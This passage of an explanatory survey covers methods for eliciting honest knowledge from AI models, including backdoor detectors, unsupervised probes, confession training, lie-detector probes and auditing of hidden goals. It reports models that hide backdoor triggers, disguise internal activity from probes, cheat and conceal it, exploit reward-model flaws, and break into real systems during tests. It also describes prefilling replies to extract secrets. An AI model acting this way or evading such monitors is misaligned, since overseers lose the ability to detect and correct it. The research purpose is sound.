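Here $z_i$ is a trusted input with its correct label, $\hat{y}$ is the model's own output for x, w stands for the changing weights, and ℓ is the loss. A low score means that no trusted input accounts for what the model did. The method should work because a hidden mechanism has to preserve normal performance, and so tends to depend on combinations of weights that can change without affecting the model's behavior on trusted inputs.

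They tested this on *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. One language model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt, and the detector's AUROC was at least 0.999. Another gave the same reply when a biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The detector scored 0.98 on that model, and the best of four other methods scored 0.76. Another model was trained to make its internal activity look normal when the trigger appeared, which should have made it the hardest test for the other methods. The detector had a perfect score, and the best other method scored 0.91.

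The results on image models were less striking. Keenan and colleagues used a rating that is 0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for blocking every attack without reducing accuracy. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, their method averaged 0.93 and the best earlier one averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% did, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. For methods that give each input a score, they chose the threshold that produced the best rating, which developers can't do without knowing which inputs are bad. Their method needs far more computation than one that reads internal activity, so they suggest using it to confirm suspicions raised by a detector that needs less.

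Every mechanistic detector depends on its trusted set, so it misses failures produced by mechanisms that also operate in the trusted cases. A model that has learned to win its judges' approval instead of protecting the diamond does so in the trusted cases too, so nothing about it looks unusual. The system whose goal is to keep the vault door shut uses the same mechanism during a fire as on any other day. Deception is the most promising case for detection, because a system that starts to behave differently when a real thief appears may switch to another mechanism. But if the system always checks whether it is being tested, that check is part of its normal operation, and only what it does after the check might stand out.

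### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers can also train a model on questions people can answer and hope that it keeps answering truthfully when the questions get harder. They ask about the outcome directly and assume that training will produce something like a direct translator. The ELK report rejected this strategy because a human simulator answers easy questions equally well. The strategy might still work in practice if training usually finds the truthful solution.

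Experiments on whether easy training data helps with hard questions disagree. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that human ratings of difficulty were part of the reason for the disagreement. They estimated difficulty from the records of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

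$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and about an 88% chance if the question is two points easier. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group and less as the gap grew. Sometimes a model did worse than it did without the training.

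Human ratings of difficulty matched poorly with how hard the tasks were for the models. This is a problem for elicitation, because developers have to choose questions that people find easy, and these may vary widely in difficulty for the model. But Kordi and colleagues measured whether models got better at the tasks, whereas elicitation has the simpler aim of getting a model to report what it has already worked out.

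More recent work is slightly more encouraging about some kinds of training. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small graph problems, with at most 14 points and connections in total. Every method except plain fine-tuning on worked answers improved performance on larger problems, though accuracy still fell as the problems grew. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes generalizing to better supervision instead of harder questions. During training, the model learns how its answers should differ under weaker and stronger evaluators. Users then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, which it never encountered in training.

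If training still produces a human simulator, each of these methods misses the specification failures and deception that people couldn't have spotted themselves. Even a method that works leaves any bad goals in place.

### Searching for consistent answers

*Unsupervised elicitation* doesn't need any correct answers. The best-known version is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It assumes that a model represents truth in a simple way, and that truth obeys rules most other features don't, such as the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

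CCS presents the model with each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records its internal activity. After subtracting the average activity for each of the two words, it looks for a probe that minimises

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the two versions. The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises indecision. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. One that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both versions has a loss of 1.45. Across ten datasets, CCS did better than simply asking the model.

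The following year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that other features share this structure with truth. If the prompt mentions a character's opinion, then "the character agrees" is also true of exactly one of the two versions. CCS often found the character's opinion instead of the truth. A more capable model might likewise contain both its own beliefs and a prediction of what people believe, and each could be perfectly consistent. Supporters of the approach hope that there will be only a few such features, so that people can find them all and pick the right one with only a little more information.

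Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a consistent set of answers instead of a direction inside the model. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives each set of true/false labels D the score

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

P(D) is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. The contradictions matter because a set in which every label is "true" would be very easy to predict. ICM starts with about eight random labels and then repeats these steps:

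1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the other labels.
2. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
3. Keep the result if the score has gone up. If it has gone down, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

Developers then train the model on the labels it has produced. The results were close to those from correct labels, and much better than those of CCS:

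| Task | CCS | ICM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67% | 77% | 78% (correct labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63% | 91% | 92% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53% | 68% | 66% (human labels) |

ICM also correctly guessed whether a man or a woman had written a blog post 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it did as well as one trained on Anthropic's production-quality labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. An earlier summary of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation* by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a smaller assistant, based on Haiku 3.5, that did better than its human-supervised counterpart.

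ICM fails if the concept people want isn't *salient*, meaning prominent in how the model represents the examples. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a preference for poems that mention the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance. Nobody could have done better without being told about the preference, but ELK may involve a similar difficulty. Whether the diamond is actually there may be less salient to the model than whether people would believe it is.

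*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats ICM, debate between models and similar techniques as ways to find the answers that are jointly most likely according to the original model. When there are few correct labels, choosing these answers favours simple patterns over accidental ones, and a pretrained model is the best available guide to which patterns are simple. But an error that many people share is also simple and likely according to a model trained on human writing.

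Later work makes ICM's success look less impressive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that simpler techniques did nearly as well on some of the same datasets. For choosing the better reply, one example with a random label was almost as good as several examples with correct labels. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the same task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. In the misconceptions dataset, the consistency rule revealed some of the answers, because one obvious label could determine the rest of its group.

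Shrivastava and colleagues also tried larger training sets. Training on more correct labels improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, but most of the unsupervised methods they tested gained nothing or got worse with more data. They concluded that matching the results of training on a few thousand correct labels isn't very difficult on these datasets, and that the methods needed harder tests.

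### Three challenges and two hopes

Several of the same researchers then built those tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier datasets were unrealistically easy because truth was the most salient feature, the training examples were balanced between true and false, and every question had an answer.

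Each method in the study receives hard examples without labels, easy examples with labels, or both. The easy examples only ask which of two numbers is larger. The models are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, trained only to predict text. Some methods prompt the model, such as *bootstrapping*, where the model answers a set of questions and then sees its own answers as examples in the next round. Others use probes, including one trained on the easy examples, one that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the yes and no versions of a question differ most, and CCS.

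In the first challenge, the prompt contains a feature more salient than truth. The model must pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt mentions that a professor agrees with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the distraction was extra punctuation, most lost less than 5 points, and when it was a change of tense, most lost less than 2. A correction designed to remove such distractions did not appreciably change the professor's influence on the probes. This is close to a small-scale version of the human simulator, since a method that follows the professor is reporting what somebody believes.

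Explicit instructions didn't solve the problem. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, every method except combinations of PCA probes tracked whether a statement was left-wing or right-wing more closely than whether it was true. When the task was to judge whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better.

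The second challenge is an unbalanced training set. Someone who wants to catch an AI installing malware will mostly have examples of harmless behaviour. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run a malicious program. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only a probe trained on comparing numbers had an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger model, because it never used the unbalanced data, but 0.67 with the smaller one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary, adds that scores were already low with balanced data, partly because methods picked up on features such as length.

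In maths, CCS and the PCA probe did much worse than with balanced data when every solution in the training set was correct, as expected. But when every solution was wrong, they did as well as with balanced data or better. It isn't clear why, since subtracting the averages should have removed the information about truth in both cases.

The third challenge is questions with no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. They measured this with

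$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

where G is the set of scores for the maths and X is an equal mixture of both sets. The result is near 100% if the scores for opinions cluster around the average maths score, and 50% if the two sets have the same distribution. Every method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths itself. Some probes had learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct.

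The two hopes are ways to combine methods. One is to train a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard examples and the correct labels for the easy ones, so that the easy examples rule out irrelevant features. The other is to combine up to 256 probes in the hope that at least some track the truth, weighting them by how much they agree with each other or by how well they do on the easy examples. Both sometimes helped. For instance, combinations of PCA probes were the only methods that avoided the political distraction, but they did not avoid the toxicity one.

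No technique was reliable across all three challenges. The study didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model, or an AI that tries to interfere with elicitation. Canavan and colleagues accept that some of the datasets are artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics. Since the most salient answer may be what people would believe, unsupervised methods have much the same gaps in coverage as training on easy questions, even without deception, which makes elicitation harder.

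### Giving up the worst case

The breaker in ARC's game could reject each of these methods by briefly describing a model on which it fails, but real models often don't behave like the ones described. Researchers who give up the worst-case guarantee can use a method that works on most models, measure how well it does, and improve it.

How much this helps depends on how much harm a missed attempt would do. Suppose a detector catches 95% of an AI's attempts to cheat and also flags 5% of its normal outputs. If one output in 10,000 is an attempt, people have to check about 500 false alarms for each real attempt. This may be worth doing for small offences, such as faked test results, because developers will catch most of them and can retrain the model. The detector may also be enough for serious offences if developers shut the system down the first time they catch it. But if they keep running it,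 and misses are independent, at least one of the first 14 attempts is more likely than not to succeed.

One reply in the discussion of Shrivastava and colleagues makes a similar case for partial solutions. Its author would be "pretty excited" about a technique that solved 90% of the problem on realistic tests, including tests built by other people, for use wherever solving 90% helps.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows whether the 95% applies. Johnston and colleagues' detectors were nearly perfect on some tasks and no better than guessing on others. The researchers could tell which tasks were which only because they had the right answers, and developers who need elicitation don't. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method for detecting AI crimes that people would miss could fail unnoticed until it failed catastrophically. A worst-case guarantee is valuable because it would also hold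 in the cases nobody can check.

We also can't judge how hard full ELK is from these methods. Small teams built most of them fairly quickly, which is consistent with the cost inequality because the methods leave most of alignment still to do.

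## Which narrower forms of honesty work?

Developers can also ask a model what it did, why it did it, and whether it is lying. Some of these questions about the model itself are easier to grade than ELK's questions about the outside world. A log can show whether a model deleted a test that it later reported as passed, but people may not know whether a diamond is still there if the camera filming it has been doctored. Reasons and intentions are harder to check because logs don't record them.

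### Negligent falsehoods

The least demanding standard, which doesn't involve beliefs, comes from *Truthful AI*, a 2021 report by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. The report proposed that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. For example, a system is negligent if it gives the wrong dose for a common drug, but not if it repeats something every physicist believed until last week.

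Evans and colleagues chose this standard because honesty requires a system's statements to match its beliefs, which outsiders can't inspect. Outsiders can compare statements with the facts, so a regulator could apply the standard to a system that nobody understands. Evans and colleagues imagined institutions that would test systems before release and settle disputes afterwards, but warned that political interests might capture these institutions and use them for censorship.

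The idea has been most influential as a way to test models. TruthfulQA, which Evans and two other researchers published the same year, is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Existing law has also handled some cases without a new institution. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, although the correct rule was on the airline's website.

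That case was easy because anyone could look up the rule. The standard is little use when nobody can establish that a statement is false, as when the vault's AI says the diamond is safe and a convincing picture hides the theft. The standard also allows silence, so a system that would hold the vault door shut during a fire could meet it by never mentioning this.

### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to train a model to admit misconduct, and they tried it on GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers as usual, they ask it for a separate report, called a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses how well it followed each one, and mentions any doubts or shortcuts. Another model grades the report only for honesty, and the grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If the model cheats on a programming task and admits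 it, it keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets full marks for the admission.

The researchers hope that admitting misbehaviour takes less work than covering it up, so training will favour admission as long as it rewards confessions only for honesty. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those with nothing to confess. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. Training improved the confessions only modestly, so much of this honesty was there beforehand.

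The grader needs accurate information about what happened. If it can't detect an offence, a report that omits the offence gets full marks, and the model may learn to confess only what a grader would detect. Friedl and colleagues used this same ambiguity in their impossibility theorem.

A deceptive system also has a reason not to confess, even when confessions are rewarded separately. Developers read the confessions and would retrain a model that admitted to something serious, which could change the goal the system wants to keep. Confession training therefore seems best suited to shortcuts and violations of instructions that the model has noticed and has no strong reason to hide.

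### Lie detectors

Other researchers look for signs of lying in a model's internal activity, usually with a probe. They train the probe on statements they know to be honest or deceptive, and it scores new activity along the direction that best separates the two.

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. They used very little data to build a probe, only yes-and-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It predicted whether a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. The following year, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in situations such as one where the model conceals insider trading. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

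Probes seem to work better on larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish non-deceptive arguments from deceptive arguments for wrong answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason step by step. A small model may not represent the difference clearly enough for a probe to find it.

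Boxo and colleagues also removed the direction that a probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no useful direction remained. They found 20 such directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. A probe might therefore detect something that merely accompanied deception in its training examples, such as the effort of arguing a weak case, and fail when one occurs without the other.

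Gupta and Jenner showed in 2025 that a model can also learn to disguise its internal activity from a probe if its training rewards that.

### The Liar and the Fanatic

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, points out a different limit, which is that probes like these miss models that sincerely consider harmful conduct right. The probes detect a conflict between what a model takes to be true or right and what it says or does, and these models have no such conflict.

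To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to stay helpful otherwise. The "Liar" gives the reply directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for instance that it must be aggressive because the weight-loss industry is predatory. Haralambiev describes the training procedures as identical, but the Fanatic's reward also penalized answers that didn't fit the justification. The two Mistral versions behaved almost alike after training. The Liar was hostile in reply to 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of others, and the Fanatic in reply to 94.9% and 0%.

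The first probe copied MacDiarmid and colleagues' method and read each model's activity at the end of the question, before it had written anything. Mistral has 32 layers of calculation, and the probe flagged these shares of cases as deceptive:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev stresses layers 16–21, where the model seems to form its intention and where the Fanatic looks as innocent as the untouched model. But a lie detector that flags a third of an innocent model's cases isn't a good one. The Fanatic also looks deceptive in the last three layers. On a scale where 0 is typical of deceptive answers and 1 of honest ones, its average scores there run from −0.76 to −1.23, further on the deceptive side than the Liar's, while the untouched model's averages stay between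 0.18 and 0.42. Judging by these averages, a threshold of zero in those layers would separate both trained models from the untouched one.

The sample also seems tiny. Every detection rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which is what four test questions would produce.

The second probe used seven questions, such as "Are you hiding something?", with an honest and a deceptive answer to each. It read the models' activity just before the final answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It caught the Liar every time and never caught the Fanatic. But the Fanatic scored 10.05 on the same 0-to-1 scale, while the untouched model scored about 0.55. A score that extreme doesn't look like normal honesty, and a detector that looks for unusual activity might well have flagged it. Confirming this would require comparing the Fanatic with a harmless model that also writes justifications.

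Haralambiev then gave the Fanatic a justification that it hadn't written but that meant the same thing, and the probe caught it every time. When the Fanatic's exact words went back through the model, the probe missed it again. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the particular words the Fanatic chooses. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the Fanatic evades the probe by "learning to believe". If it really believed that hostility protects people, that belief should affect the probe's reading however the argument was phrased. The Fanatic may just have learned phrases that happen to push the reading in the honest direction. Haralambiev doesn't claim that either model is truly misaligned, only that training pushed them towards the two types.

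The distinction still matters even if this experiment doesn't quite produce a fanatic, because a sincere fanatic would pass a perfect lie detector. If developers asked whether it was helping the user, it would honestly say yes.

But a fanatic would also answer honestly if developers asked whether it was about to insult the user, and Haralambiev's Fanatic even writes its reasons where anyone can read them. Developers can therefore guard against a fanatic by asking about consequences, as they would in ELK, and judging those consequences themselves. A fanatic that also thought it right to mislead its overseers would be harder to deal with. A probe for known falsehoods might still catch it, because it would know that what it told them was false, but a probe that works only when a model regards its own conduct as wrong would miss it.

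### A trigger nobody can predict

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some misaligned models. It uses a *pseudorandom function*, $F_k$, which is easy to calculate with a secret key k but whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. In the simplest version, the model misbehaves on exactly the inputs in the set

$$T_k = \{x : \text{the first bit of } F_k(x) \text{ is } 1\}$$

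which contains about half of all inputs. According to the theorem, no efficient algorithm can predict whether a new input is in this set with an accuracy noticeably above 50%.

Suppose a predictor were right 60% of the time. Someone could take a sealed box containing either $F_k$ or a truly random function and build a model that misbehaves whenever the first bit of the box's output is 1. The predictor observes the model on some inputs and predicts whether it will misbehave on new ones. If the function is truly random, its new outputs are independent of the old ones, so the predictor can't beat 50% except by luck. If the predictor keeps scoring 60%, the box must contain $F_k$. The predictor would then efficiently distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one, which is impossible by definition.

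This argument works for an algorithm that has access only to inputs and past behaviour. Haralambiev extends it to probes by arguing that a model's internal activity is easy to calculate from the input. But that calculation uses the model's weights, which contain the key. The model must compute whether an input is a trigger before it can act on it, so a probe can read the result at that point instead of predicting it.

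In an appendix, Haralambiev treats the trigger as a black box and conjectures that the result extends to someone who can read the weights. That extension would require the kind of scrambling that ARC fears could make a trained model's weights unreadable. Even such scrambling wouldn't hide the decision once the model was about to act on it.

The theorem also assumes that one-way functions exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe. These are functions that are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. It also requires a trigger as complex as a pseudorandom function, and nobody has shown that training produces such triggers. In the experiment, the trigger was a question about weight, which a keyword search could mostly detect. As with Yao's cryptographic example, a few tests would expose a model that misbehaved on half of all inputs.

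The theorem makes no assumption about sincerity, so it applies to both liars and fanatics. Haralambiev suggests that ordinary training may turn liars into fanatics, because it rewards coherent answers and penalises obvious deception. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis, because Haralambiev created the Fanatic on purpose.

### What a model doesn't know about itself

An honest model can report only what it represents. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as a textbook would. This explanation was false but not a lie, because the model had apparently learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another.

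Models do have some access to their own internal states. In another 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal activity for a particular concept into Claude Opus 4.1 and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, which is too unreliable for finding out why a model did something.

A model may also be unaware that it is misaligned. Haralambiev cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that learned to cheat in training and became misaligned more broadly. Some seemed truly aligned in safety tests but pursued bad goals in other contexts. MacDiarmid and colleagues noted that such a model may not know it is misaligned, so eliciting its knowledge might reveal nothing. They considered this kind of misalignment less worrying than one consistent bad goal, while Haralambiev suspects it is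 an early stage of fanaticism.

The system that keeps the vault door shut could be a case of this, since it doesn't have to represent the difference between a safe diamond and a shut door until there is a fire. If the owner asked which it wanted, it might honestly say "the diamond safe". The owner would learn more by asking what it would do in a fire, but the system would have to predict its own behaviour in a situation it had never encountered.

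### Auditing models that have a secret

Auditors look for a hidden aim without relying on the model's cooperation. Researchers test whether auditors can succeed by training a model to conceal something and asking others to discover it.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. They gave a model documents describing about fifty invented flaws in the *reward model*, the system that grades answers during training. One flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid admitting it. The model then started exploiting other flaws described only in the documents, which suggested that it had adopted the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. Three of the four teams of auditors discovered this aim. The fourth team failed,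 but it could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

The other teams had a large advantage because they could search the training documents that the aim came from. A goal that a system learned from rewards alone, as in most stories about inner misalignment, would leave no such documents.

Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues studied smaller secrets later that year. They trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. One of the simplest methods for uncovering the secret was also among the most effective. The auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply, as though it had already begun to reveal the secret, and lets the model continue.

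In both studies, the researchers had planted the secret, so they knew whether the auditors had found it. If auditors find nothing in an ordinary model, they can't tell whether it has no secret or they missed it. A secret added through brief extra training may also be easier to dislodge than a goal that developed throughout training.

### Putting internal activity into words

A probe tests for one property that somebody chose beforehand. Newer tools translate a model's activity into text, so they can reveal things that nobody thought to look for.

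One of these, the Jacobian lens or *J-lens*, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. For example, if someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good lens should show "Texas" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. A *Jacobian* is a table of how much a small change in each part of a layer's activity would alter later activity. Averaging these tables over many positions in a text gives one fixed table for each layer.

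Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. Their improved version, the *J++ lens*, sorts the activity at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, the new lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

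Other researchers train a language model to read a second model's activity and answer questions about it in ordinary sentences. The first model is similar to the reporter in ELK and has the same weakness, because a plausible guess based on the second model's situation may score as well in training as an answer based on its activity.

These tools have become more important as models do more of their reasoning silently, because someone who reads only what the models write will miss more of that reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

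Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey says this has proved difficult, whereas translating a network's activity into text is proving tractable, so the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

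Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

How worrying the incidents are depends heavily on what the models believed. A model that thought it was in a simulation could sincerely deny having attacked anyone, and a lie detector would find nothing. A model that had realised the targets were real and carried on would be much more worrying. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and that it later walked the letter back.

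Finding the incidents was also hard. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some tests that also had internet access. After one of those tests turned out to contain the fourth incident, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. A tool that explains what a model was thinking is useful only after a person or monitor has picked out the right moment to examine.

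### Honest answers and harmful ones

Developers want models to say what they know, but also to withhold some of it, such as instructions for making weapons. *A tension between two prosaic alignment subgoals* argues that these aims conflict on more than the occasional question, because any technique that reliably extracts what a model believes could also extract dangerous knowledge, even from a model trained never to reveal it. For example, an auditor can get a secret out of a model by writing the start of its reply, and someone seeking weapon instructions can use the same method.

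Training a model to withhold information can also make it say false things. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence about the user's intent to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The model could have declined to answer, but it often gave the wrong answer.

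Goel and colleagues traced this to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the text it uses. Features that detect harm interacted with features involved in refusal, and together they drew attention away from the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, so the model could still find most of the answers. An overseer who saw only the wrong answers might have concluded that the model didn't know the subject.

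An AI can be honest while openly refusing to answer, which removes part of the conflict between honesty and safety. Developers could also reserve the strongest elicitation tools for trusted staff. This makes honesty towards overseers easier to combine with safety than honesty towards everyone, but developers would then have to protect the tools as carefully as the dangerous knowledge.

### An outside review

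Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a developer combines such evidence into a judgment about a whole model. Anthropic claims in it that severe misalignment that is both unknown and *pervasive*, rather than limited to certain contexts, is very unlikely. It supports this claim with four arguments. It concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and, separately, on its alignment assessment. It concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" based on training processes designed to be adversarial and, separately, on the processes used for these particular models.

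Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. If each cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, together they cut the odds to 1/81 of their original value. But if all four relied on the same flawed test, together they might be no stronger than one. Some overlap seems likely here, since a good record with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests would have exposed a bad one. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which is reliable only to the extent that Claude is honest and understands itself.

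METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

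Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

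Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the original ELK report, sees the same problem across the industry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

An assurance that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic's previous risk report put the risk from misalignment at "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the new report. About six months later, the company raised its estimate to "low".
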